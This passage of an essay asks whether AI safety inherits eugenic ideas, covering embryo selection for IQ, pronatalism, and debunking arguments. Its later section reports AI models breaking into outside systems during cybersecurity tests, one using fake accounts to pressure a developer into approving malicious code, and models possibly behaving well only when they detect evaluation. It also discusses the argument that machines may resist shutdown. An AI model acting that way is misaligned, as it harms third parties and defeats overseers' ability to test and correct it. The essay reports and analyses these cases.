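In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also substituted specific abilities for IQ. He argued that if somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. So he listed abilities it might have, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. Although he was interested in the heredity of IQ, he did not think IQ was a useful measure of machines.

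One could object that choosing the tasks brings the old values back in. For example, OpenAI's definition of AGI covers "economically valuable work", which leaves out most of the care that people give one another without pay. This matters a great deal if people use the scores to decide whose work to respect, but it matters less for judging danger, because a system that can break into a power station is dangerous regardless of how much people value that skill.

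Some looser claims fail if "intelligence" means performance at particular tasks. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both used a diagram that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein along one line, with superintelligence far beyond them. The diagram does rank people, though it puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, whereas a eugenicist needs the difference between them to be large. A single line cannot represent performance at particular tasks, because a calculator beats Einstein at arithmetic and loses to the mouse at finding food. Spearman's *g* cannot provide the line either, because it summarises how abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate quite differently in machines.

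If intelligence has no single ordering, only part of the case for an intelligence explosion holds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially without such an ordering. I. J. Good's argument does not need one if it is only about skill at designing AI systems. But then it would not follow that each new system improved at everything else, or that the process would go on for long.

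The hope that enough intelligence will end disease and poverty also becomes less certain, since poverty may persist for reasons that have little to do with anyone's ability to solve problems. The same is true of the belief that more intelligent beings deserve to inherit the world, since few people would give it to whoever scored best on a set of tests. This belief is the closest to Galton's, but not everyone who hopes for superintelligent successors holds it. Yudkowsky wanted them to care about one another and enjoy existing, which a high test score doesn't guarantee.

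## Pronatalism and genetic selection as evidence

Galton wanted the ablest people to marry early and have more children. Elon Musk has said something similar, a small movement campaigns for higher birth rates, and companies in the United States sell parents predictions of how intelligent each of their embryos would become. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, is one of many critics who see the old eugenics programme returning as a consumer service. Even if these critics are right, their argument would support the fourth link only if the people involved had something to do with AI safety.

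### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) starts with hormones that make a woman's ovaries ripen several eggs at once. Doctors collect the eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for several days. An embryologist can then take a few cells from each embryo for testing. For more than two decades, clinics have used such tests to avoid transferring embryos with a missing chromosome or the mutation for a disease like Tay-Sachs. Intelligence is much harder to test for, because thousands of genetic variants each affect it slightly.

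To build a polygenic score for intelligence, researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of adults and estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with better results on cognitive tests. To score an embryo, a laboratory counts its copies of each variant, multiplies each count by that variant's estimate and adds up the results. The parents compare the scores and decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. They can choose only among the embryos they have, because the procedure doesn't change any DNA.

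A score can also look better than it is. Some variants are more common in prosperous families or in particular ethnic groups, whose children do well on tests for social reasons. A score that includes those variants will predict results among unrelated people even if the variants don't affect the brain. It will be much less useful to a couple, because their embryos all have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same home. Scott Alexander's post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which compares the companies' claims and discloses his conflicts of interest, explains that this is why the companies need to test their scores on pairs of siblings.

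### The arithmetic

Suppose a couple transfers the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of *n*. Its average advantage over an embryo picked at random is:

expected gain = e(n) × s

- e(n) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.
- s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings, which measures how far apart the embryos' predictions tend to be.

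A more accurate score makes s larger. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. If a score explains a share r² of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a variance of 15² × r² across the population, but only about half of that variance is among siblings. So s = 15 × √(r²/2). Because of the square root, a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Adding embryos helps even less, since choosing from a hundred instead of ten increases the gain by only about 60%.

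Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed in "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (2014) that s was 7.5 points, so the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their table, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. But the formula gives an s of 7.5 only if the score explains half of all the variance in IQ, and no score has come close to that. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what advances in genetics might one day make possible.

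Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how much parents could gain by selecting embryos with existing polygenic scores. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among a group of young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated each pair's children, and compared the top-scoring child with the average. The gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the typical yield of one round of IVF.

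Scores have improved since then. Kirkegaard's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that Herasight, which launched publicly in 2025, has a score that explains 16% of the variance. In September 2026, its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it says explains about 19%. Nucleus estimates an average difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points.

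Putting each share of variance into the formula gives these gains in IQ points:

| Estimate | Variance explained | s | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Herasight | 16% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Independent writers disagree about how much further the scores can improve. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen put the maximum gain from ten embryos at about 9 IQ points, assuming that common variants explain a third of the variance in IQ. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev based his estimate on how much genes explain within families and put the maximum at no more than about 6. For comparison, he noted that one person's results on two tests differ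 by 8 points on average. Nucleus's figure of 7.2 is already above Gusev's maximum, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Nobody has measured the gain in children born after polygenic screening, and *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the screening experimental for this reason.

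An average gain also guarantees very little for any one couple. Karavani and colleagues modelled parents of average intelligence choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explained 15% of the variance, roughly what Herasight now reports. Even on generous assumptions, the child's IQ could fall anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also applied the better-developed score for height to 28 large families with grown children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

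Jonathan Anomaly, the author of "Defending Eugenics", now works for Herasight. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with him, lists other things that would reduce the gain. Older women produce fewer usable embryos, and the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Parents who select for several traits at once gain less on each. Some variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia. Most parents also do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

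Embryo selection would do very little to improve the nation's heredity. IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births in 2023. If all of those parents had chosen the best of five embryos using a score as good as Nucleus claims, the average IQ of that year's babies would have risen by about 0.14 points. Selection could still widen the gap between the children of rich parents and everyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered iterated embryo selection, which could do far more. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Iterated embryo selection* credits the technique to a 2009 proposal by Shulman. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Each round might take six months or less, so many generations of selection could pass before anybody was born. The children would be less closely related to the couple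 who raised them, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might put parents off. Nobody can yet make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

### The companies and their investors

Genomic Prediction, which the physicist Stephen Hsu co-founded, and Orchid, which Noor Siddiqui runs, have focused on disease risk. Nucleus and Herasight also predict intelligence. Nucleus opened its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and advertises it with the slogan "Have your best baby". By December 2026 it offered to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

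On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, advised Nucleus to change or drop some of its claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinics to offer, and that selecting embryos for height or intelligence was outside its field.

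The psychologist Eric Turkheimer has called Nucleus a "new eugenics" company. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, replies in a statement quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics* that it only gives people information to help their child. If that is really all he wants, he has a fair defence under Wilson's definition, which depends on the aim of improving a population. The marketing appeals to parents' ambitions for their own children. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Hsu's prediction that people would want a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. Fechtel (2026) complains in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that companies like Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. That is a serious complaint, but it is about competition between families, not a plan to improve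 the species.

Some onlookers do have such a plan. Kirkegaard greeted Herasight's score with "Maybe we aren't doomed by dysgenics after all!" He hoped that a private service might remedy the decline Galton feared, which is a eugenic hope even though it involves no coercion.

The technique's connection to eugenics is better documented than transhumanism's. The historian Emily Merchant, whose work UC Davis describes in its magazine, traces the genetic study of social outcomes back through behaviour genetics to the eugenicists. Researchers in that tradition developed the tests and statistics that a polygenic score for IQ depends on. But they did so in university departments of psychology and genetics, without relying on the Extropians.

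The investors in embryo screening have closer ties to AI. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, has backed Nucleus, and Sam Altman invested in Genomic Prediction. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested in Orchid. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman and Armstrong had also invested in Preventive, a startup that hopes to edit embryos to prevent disease. These investments fit Torres's description of a worldview common among the heads of technology companies, but they are much weaker evidence about AI safety. Thiel was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, but in lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as an example of someone who might turn out to be the Antichrist, on the grounds that such people want to stop science.

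### Who should have more children?

In most rich countries, women now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady without immigration. People worry about this for ordinary reasons, such as who will pay for pensions and staff hospitals. A proposal for everybody to have more children is not eugenics. First-wave eugenicists were alarmed by how many children poor people had, and would have considered such a proposal reckless.

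Musk, who has at least fourteen children, says that collapsing birth rates threaten civilisation more than global warming does. His remarks suggest that he also cares about who has children. In Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, he said that "smart people should have kids as well" and that he had noticed many very smart women having one child or none. He denied meaning that *only* smart people should have children. Shivon Zilis, the mother of several of his children, told a later biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he wants smart people to have children and had encouraged her to. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the couple had used Orchid's test for at least one child.

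Musk's advice to smart people is positive eugenics much as Galton described it, but without the financial incentives. He may never have read Galton. Anyone who believes that intelligence is largely inherited and sees clever friends remaining childless could reach the same conclusion. His remarks are therefore good evidence that a eugenic idea is current in Silicon Valley, but they do little to establish how it got there.

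Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who run the website Pronatalist.org, are the best-known campaigners for pronatalism. They used polygenic scores to choose among their embryos. They oppose state coercion and say they want many different cultures to survive the fall in birth rates. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Jaan Tallinn, who is among the largest donors to AI safety, had given their foundation just under half a million dollars in 2022. This is a real financial connection between the two causes, but a small one, since Tallinn gives away tens of millions of dollars in a typical year. His grant to the Collinses also does not commit the other organisations he supports to pronatalism.

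The pronatalists' main conference, NatalCon, met in Austin, Texas, in 2023 and 2025. Politico reported that its organiser, Kevin Dolan, had said on a podcast that the pronatalist and eugenic positions were "very much aligned". Attendees are less united than that suggests. Religious conservatives come because they value large families, and many of them object to IVF because it involves discarding embryos, which makes them unlikely customers for Herasight. The conference programme is devoted to marriage, fertility and family policy, and includes little about AI safety.

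Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, also comes up in these discussions. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that he had told scientists he hoped to make many women pregnant at his ranch in New Mexico, though there was no evidence that he had done it. One of his charities gave $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, which by then called itself Humanity+. Another $100,000 went towards Ben Goertzel's salary, according to Goertzel's résumé. These payments show that a man with a breeding scheme gave money to transhumanists, but not that the recipients shared the scheme or knew about it.

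### More intelligent people to solve alignment

AI safety is much more closely connected to embryo selection than to pronatalism. The best-known early analysis of selecting embryos for intelligence came from two of the field's founding institutions. Shulman wrote it with Bostrom while Shulman was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, *New Paper*, 2013) and Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute. In the abstract, they justify the subject by the importance of human ability to people, nations and scientific progress, and do not mention AI. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

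Others have since given a reason that does concern AI. They think alignment may be too difficult for anyone now alive to solve, so they want to create people who could. Yudkowsky has argued in interviews that governments should stop the development of superintelligence and scientists should use the time to make people more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, now runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic technology partly for this reason. He defends what he calls genomic liberty, under which parents rather than the state would make decisions about their children's genes.

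The most popular statement of the idea is *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong post from February 2025 that received 649 points. Its main author, who writes as GeneSmith, runs a startup that works on making many gene edits at once, and so also has a commercial interest in the idea. The post estimates that embryo selection would gain about 6 IQ points from ten embryos and 12 from five hundred, which is close to the companies' own figures. It argues that five hundred edits to a single embryo could raise IQ by about 50 points. Editing could achieve more because it changes genetic variants directly, while selection is limited to the combinations that arise by chance.

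Editing so many genes in a newly fertilised egg would probably kill it. GeneSmith therefore proposes editing stem cells instead, a few genes at a time, checking for mistakes after each round, and growing the corrected cells into an embryo. This depends on a recent method for making more powerful stem cells, which scientists have yet to show works safely in primates. Even Anomaly, whose company would benefit from public enthusiasm for such technology, told SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes together may be quite a few years away.

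The estimate of 50 points also assumes that the effects of hundreds of edits add up. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* asked what would happen if they did not, and imagined a child who could multiply twelve-digit numbers mentally but not tie a shoelace. GeneSmith's best reply is that farmers have bred chickens some forty standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by bringing existing variants together. This suggests that the effects of variants can add up to very large changes. But the post admits that nobody would enjoy the life of a modern broiler chicken, and the farmers had many generations to discard their failures.

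GeneSmith and a co-author known as kman gave somewhat different reasons when readers asked how this would help with AI. GeneSmith thought smarter people would have a much better chance of solving hard technical problems, and wanted as many such people as possible. Kman thought a few people of exceptional ability would matter more than many merely brilliant ones, because someone has to understand how to steer a superintelligence and there is no known way to check a proposed solution.

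Other members of the community have made good objections. One is that many very intelligent people are already working as hard as they can to build AGI, so more intelligence might bring the danger closer as easily as the solution. A LessWrong writer responded, not very hopefully, that geneticists might look for variants that distinguish people who reduce existential risk from people who increase it. Another reader feared that enhanced children would solve alignment and then rule the world, and suggested editing for empathy as well. Others expected the technology to reach only a small, rich minority.

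When the pseudonymous writer Ives Parr proposed genetic enhancement as a cause for effective altruists, a critic on their forum noted that it was speculative and very expensive per person, unlike the movement's usual causes. The critic found it "a bit suspicious" that Parr had chosen something so close to the community's disputes about race, genetics and intelligence. Parr answered that embryo screening, at least, already exists. The critic's suspicion is reasonable, since some people in the community hold such views, but it can't show whether the alignment argument is sincere. Kman's version, at least, only makes sense to someone who is worried about AI.

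This plan comes closer to first-wave eugenics than anything else in or near AI safety. Unlike liberal eugenicists such as Agar, people who want enhanced children to solve alignment want them partly for what they could do for everyone else. Galton wanted more men of genius for the same reason. But unlike Galton's plan, this one gives nobody a reason to prefer some couples as parents over others, because GeneSmith expects about the same gain whatever the parents' IQ. GeneSmith's hope of enhancing as many children as possible would meet Wilson's definition, but Kman's few exceptional people would not, because they would hardly alter the population's heredity.

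It is also a minority project. LessWrong readers upvoted an ambitious post, but that is not evidence that they changed what they work on. One commenter calculated that MIRI, with about $19.8 million in assets at the end of 2023, could comfortably pay for the primate experiments, but this was only a suggestion. Most AI safety researchers train, test and monitor AI systems, and their work does not depend on genetics.

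### Waiting for the children to grow up

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that a child born today will not be doing research for at least twenty years. If AGI arrives within fifteen, the child will be too late to help. The proposal argues that speeding up the technology by ten years would still reduce existential risk if AGI is forty or fifty years away. That is true, but few people who work on AI safety now expect AGI to take that long.

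GeneSmith accepted most of this objection and thought it more than 90% likely that, on the current path, AGI would come before the superbabies grew up. The research would then matter mainly if a war or an AI disaster destroyed most of the world's chip factories. Kman was less sure that superintelligence would come within twenty years and thought somebody should prepare in case it didn't. Both positions are coherent, but under both, genetic enhancement is a backup in case advanced AI takes longer than expected.

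Pronatalists who expect transformative AI soon face the same difficulty. Musk has repeatedly predicted that AI will surpass any individual human within a year or two, yet he also warns of a population collapse that would take generations. If he is right about AI, machines will be doing much of the work the missing children would have grown up to do before those children would have finished school. Bostrom followed this logic in 2002, when he judged that dysgenic pressures were too slow to matter.

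Yudkowsky's version avoids the contradiction because the halt would come first. But governments would have to hold back superintelligence until about 2050 for a child conceived by IVF in 2026 to contribute as an adult scientist.

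## Does ancestry bear on the AI risk arguments?

Even if the critics were right about all of the history, and Huxley's eugenics had passed intact through the Extropians to the founders of AI safety, that would not change how dangerous any AI system is. To establish the fifth link, that this ancestry counts against AI safety's arguments, critics therefore also have to give a reason to think that beliefs with this origin are less likely to be true, or that the people who hold them deserve less trust.

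### The genetic fallacy and its exceptions

In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) explains why it is usually a mistake to judge a belief by its origin. In Klement's example, the belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is there, whether the believer is a priest or a convict, and whether they saw the cat or imagined it after a blow to the head. Likewise, an argument is sound if its reasoning is valid and its premises are true, whoever offers it. Accepting a belief because of its origin can be just as fallacious. A politician may show courage by taking a position on gun control that loses her donations, but her courage doesn't make the position correct.

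In the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the "context of discovery", or how someone arrived at a theory, from the "context of justification", or whether the theory is well supported. According to Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who had driven him from his post in Berlin and condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

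Klement thinks textbooks go too far when they call all reasoning from origins fallacious. If a person with good eyesight says they saw a cat from a few feet away in daylight, that is an excellent reason to believe them, because beliefs formed this way are nearly always true. It is harder to use an origin against a belief. Klement's example of a bad source is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Someone who relies on it has no good reason for their beliefs, but about half of those beliefs will be true. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to show that its source is usually wrong. A teenager who always believed the opposite of what their parents believed might be such a source. Transhumanists don't have that sort of record. The Extropians were far too optimistic about nanotechnology, but they took advanced AI seriously long before most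 computer scientists did.

Origins also matter when people cite the fact that others hold a belief as evidence that it is true. Advocates of AI safety do this when they say that so many brilliant people would not be worried unless there were something to worry about. A critic may fairly reply that these people read the same blogs and live in the same houses. On Klement's account, this reply legitimately undermines the argument, though it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken. The reply is weaker when applied to people like Hinton, who came to the subject from outside those circles.

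Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* makes a related distinction between testimony and argument. A liar can give a sound argument even though his word deserves little credit. Bostrom explains why a machine with almost any goal might seek more resources, and readers can judge that reasoning for themselves. But when he or anyone else estimates the chance of extinction, readers are partly being asked to trust that person's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what has shaped it.

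### A debunking argument, premise by premise

A debunking argument tries to show that people should give up a belief because of how they came to hold it. Applied to AI risk, it would go like this:

1. People in AI safety believe that AI could cause a catastrophe because they absorbed transhumanist ideas, directly or from others.
2. Those ideas would have led them to this belief whether or not it was true.
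3. Without those ideas, the belief has no good support.
4. So they are not justified in holding it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief may be true. The first premise is true of many of the field's founders and early recruits. To connect the belief to eugenics, a critic would also have to show that transhumanists got their fear of machines from eugenicists, and the evidence suggests they got it from Butler, Turing and Good instead.

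Srinivasan calls the fault described in the second premise "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth. Her earliest example comes from the poet Xenophanes, who noticed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies and suggested that horses, if they could draw, would give theirs the bodies of horses. Transhumanism may explain the hope of a digital paradise in much the same way, since people who want to live for ever can easily imagine a future in which they do. It explains the fear less well, since Yudkowsky came to fear the machine he had set out to build. Critics can answer that people may also be drawn to warning of doom, because it gives them a chance to save the world. Nobody has settled which explanation is better. As with Klement's politician, though, Yudkowsky's conclusion isn't true just because it was unwelcome to him.

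Philosophers disagree about how worrying such influences are. G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied there tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

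Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of a memory that leads someone to believe that Tom's baby is a boy and also justifies the belief. Reading *Superintelligence* may likewise both cause a person's concern about AI and give them grounds for it. White argues that learning of an irrelevant influence on a belief is troubling only because of something else it reveals, such as disagreement among intelligent people.

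Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that such a discovery can itself be evidence of error. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video, read some data about pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden messages that made viewers misread the data. A participant can't reasonably conclude that, because pet therapy works, their video must have had no hidden messages. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it.

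A student who came to fear superintelligence after joining an AI safety group in Berkeley, but who would have become a sceptic if she had worked with Gebru, is in much the same position as Cohen. Saying that she was lucky to join the group that was right would not solve her problem. A student of Gebru's who would have come to fear superintelligence in Berkeley has the same problem. Both should be less confident and look for evidence that does not depend on what either group taught them.

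Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can succeed even in this limited way. She imagines a critic who tells her she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education. She would reply that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences, and the critic would say that this assumes what is in dispute. A debunker also risks refuting himself, because his own beliefs about what counts as knowledge depend on where and when he studied.

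### Five steps and the evidence for them

Whatever one makes of these disputes, the debunking argument fails if its third premise is false, and that depends on how much support the case for AI risk has of its own. The case has five steps:

1. AI systems will become very capable.
2. Their goals may differ from what their makers intended.
3. Such systems may resist correction.
4. The result could be catastrophic.
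5. Work done now can reduce the risk.

None of these steps concerns heredity, and none needs a single scale of intelligence.

People can check the first step by observing what AI systems do. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust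 Anthropic and METR to some extent, and METR has some connection to the lineage because it began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's former co-author. But checking this step doesn't require trusting Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

The second step has had direct support since the summer of 2026, when Anthropic began disclosing incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests by the same outside partner. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real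 and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents show that a capable system can do real damage that nobody wanted while carrying out a task. They do not show a system developing a goal of its own, since people had set the models hacking tasks, given them false information about where they were, and removed the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. The incidents also do not show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, but flagged only 2% as showing signs of internet access and used Claude to review those. An earlier, much narrower search had missed the fourth incident.

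A separate incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This was also a cybersecurity test, and one incident can't show how the model would behave in ordinary use. But manipulating a person to complete a task is much closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about.

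The third step has less direct support. Breaking into a computer differs from resisting correction, and the main reason to expect resistance is still the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Anyone can examine that reasoning, and researchers can test whether real systems behave as it predicts. But some models can tell when they are in a test, and a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get the same results as one that always behaved well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

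The fourth step, that the result could be catastrophic, needs more judgement because it depends on systems that do not exist yet. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was right. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

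The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is evidence against the view that Anthropic's models were already likely to cause a catastrophe in July. It is much less reassuring about later models, because limited ability gives less protection as ability grows. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". The change from "very low" to "low" suggests that Anthropic has become somewhat more worried, but these are staff judgements about different models and were not measured on one scale.

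Other companies have also let outsiders examine AI risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

One piece of evidence on the fifth step could count for or against it. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Better training would mean that safety work is achieving something, but if the models detected the evaluation, the tests have become less informative and nobody knows whether the models are safer. People who work in AI safety have an obvious interest in believing that their work helps. Their critics can also point out that people who feared AGI founded some of the companies now racing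 to build it.

The debunking argument's third premise is therefore false for the first two steps, which have good support independent of transhumanism. The third step has a theoretical argument that people can assess on its merits. The last two steps have some independent support, but not enough to distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 30% chance. When someone gives such a number, it is fair to wonder how much the people they have spent time with influenced it.

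### Escaping control and the posthuman future

Many longtermists believe both that AI could escape human control and that a vast posthuman future outweighs the needs of people alive today. But a person can accept either claim and reject the other, because the first is about machines and the second is about value.

The case for preventing AI from killing everyone depends on counting future people only if the risk is very small. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is 80 million lives, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. That is reason enough to act, even for someone who cares nothing about posthumans. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and fighting malaria is plainly more urgent, unless one also counts people who may live in the future. With ten quadrillion of them, a one-in-a-billion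 chance means an expected loss of ten million lives.

Brennan argues that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around odds like one in a billion, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon. Brennan also points out that most of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, so caring about future people isn't peculiar to transhumanists. Letting the number of possible digital people decide what to do now is more peculiar, and critics are right to demand a separate argument for that.

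The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a discreditable history could trouble our ethical and political outlook but not our scientific one. Physicists who accepted Newton's theory had reason, by their own standards, to accept Einstein's, which explains why Newton's works so well in familiar cases. Defenders of the French monarchy had no comparable reason to become liberals, so in Williams's view liberalism did not necessarily prevail by winning an argument.

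If Williams is right, the origins of longtermist values matter more than the origins of claims about machines. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, objects that Williams compared scientific theories with their close predecessors but liberalism with a distant rival. Liberals who opposed empire could appeal to principles that imperialist liberals already held, much as Einstein's supporters could appeal to what Newton's supporters accepted. So a bad origin doesn't refute a value any more than it refutes a factual claim. But an engineer who is wrong about a machine may find out when it fails, whereas no experiment can show whether a galaxy of digital minds would be worth more than we are. Because there are fewer ways to correct a founder's preferences than a founder's claims about machines, it is more useful to know what those preferences were.

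### What a legislator might ask

Ancestry can affect what people count as success. For Bostrom, a permanent ban on superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe, while someone who only wants human beings to survive and govern themselves could consider the same ban a complete success. A legislator who hears both of them recommend "reducing existential risk" should ask what each hopes to preserve.

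A field's ancestry can also affect whose harms its members count. If the founders of AI safety were thinking about the fate of the species, their successors may not have thought to ask who would lose a job or be refused a loan in the meantime. That might help explain why so few safety papers mention race. Donors can reinforce such habits by funding work on problems they already find interesting. These are only possible explanations, and testing them would mean examining grants, hiring and research agendas.

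Ancestry matters most when someone asks to be trusted. A chief executive who says his company can build a superintelligence safely, but keeps most of the evidence confidential, is asking the public to take his word for it. The public is entitled to know whether he hopes digital beings will eventually replace us, because that affects what he means by "safely". By the same reasoning, Bostrom's 1996 email may be a reason to be wary of his judgement about which groups of people matter, but it is no reason to doubt his paperclip machine example.

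### The critics' reply

Many critics would say that they set out to explain why powerful people are trying to build AGI and how talk of extinction serves those people, not to refute an argument about machines. Torres can credibly say this, since they also fear an uncontrollable superintelligence.

Srinivasan defends this kind of genealogy. On her reading, Nietzsche cared less about whether modern morality was true than about its effect, which he thought was to hold back exceptional people. Her more recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argued that talk of human rights has helped powerful countries justify intervening in weaker ones while global inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for failing to transform the world. Srinivasan answers that Moyn was describing how people use human rights, not blaming the rights themselves.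 Talk of AI safety could likewise be useful to companies even though the danger is real.

Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, also separates the question of whether a genealogical critique is fallacious from whether it is worthless. A critique that fails to refute a belief may still lead people to notice whom the belief benefits.

The reply is good, but it changes what the critics have to prove. Srinivasan notes that Nietzsche himself warned against mistaking a thing's original purpose for its present one. Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is of little help in showing what talk of AI safety does now, so critics need evidence about lobbying, contracts and company policies.

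The reply also doesn't cover everything that critics have said. Gebru has called superintelligence "hype", and some people in AI ethics have dismissed concern about alignment because of its ancestry. Those are judgements about whether the danger exists, and claims about people's motives can't support them. A man who sells fire insurance profits when people worry about fires, but his profit isn't evidence that houses don't burn down.

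### Statistics, birth control and conservation

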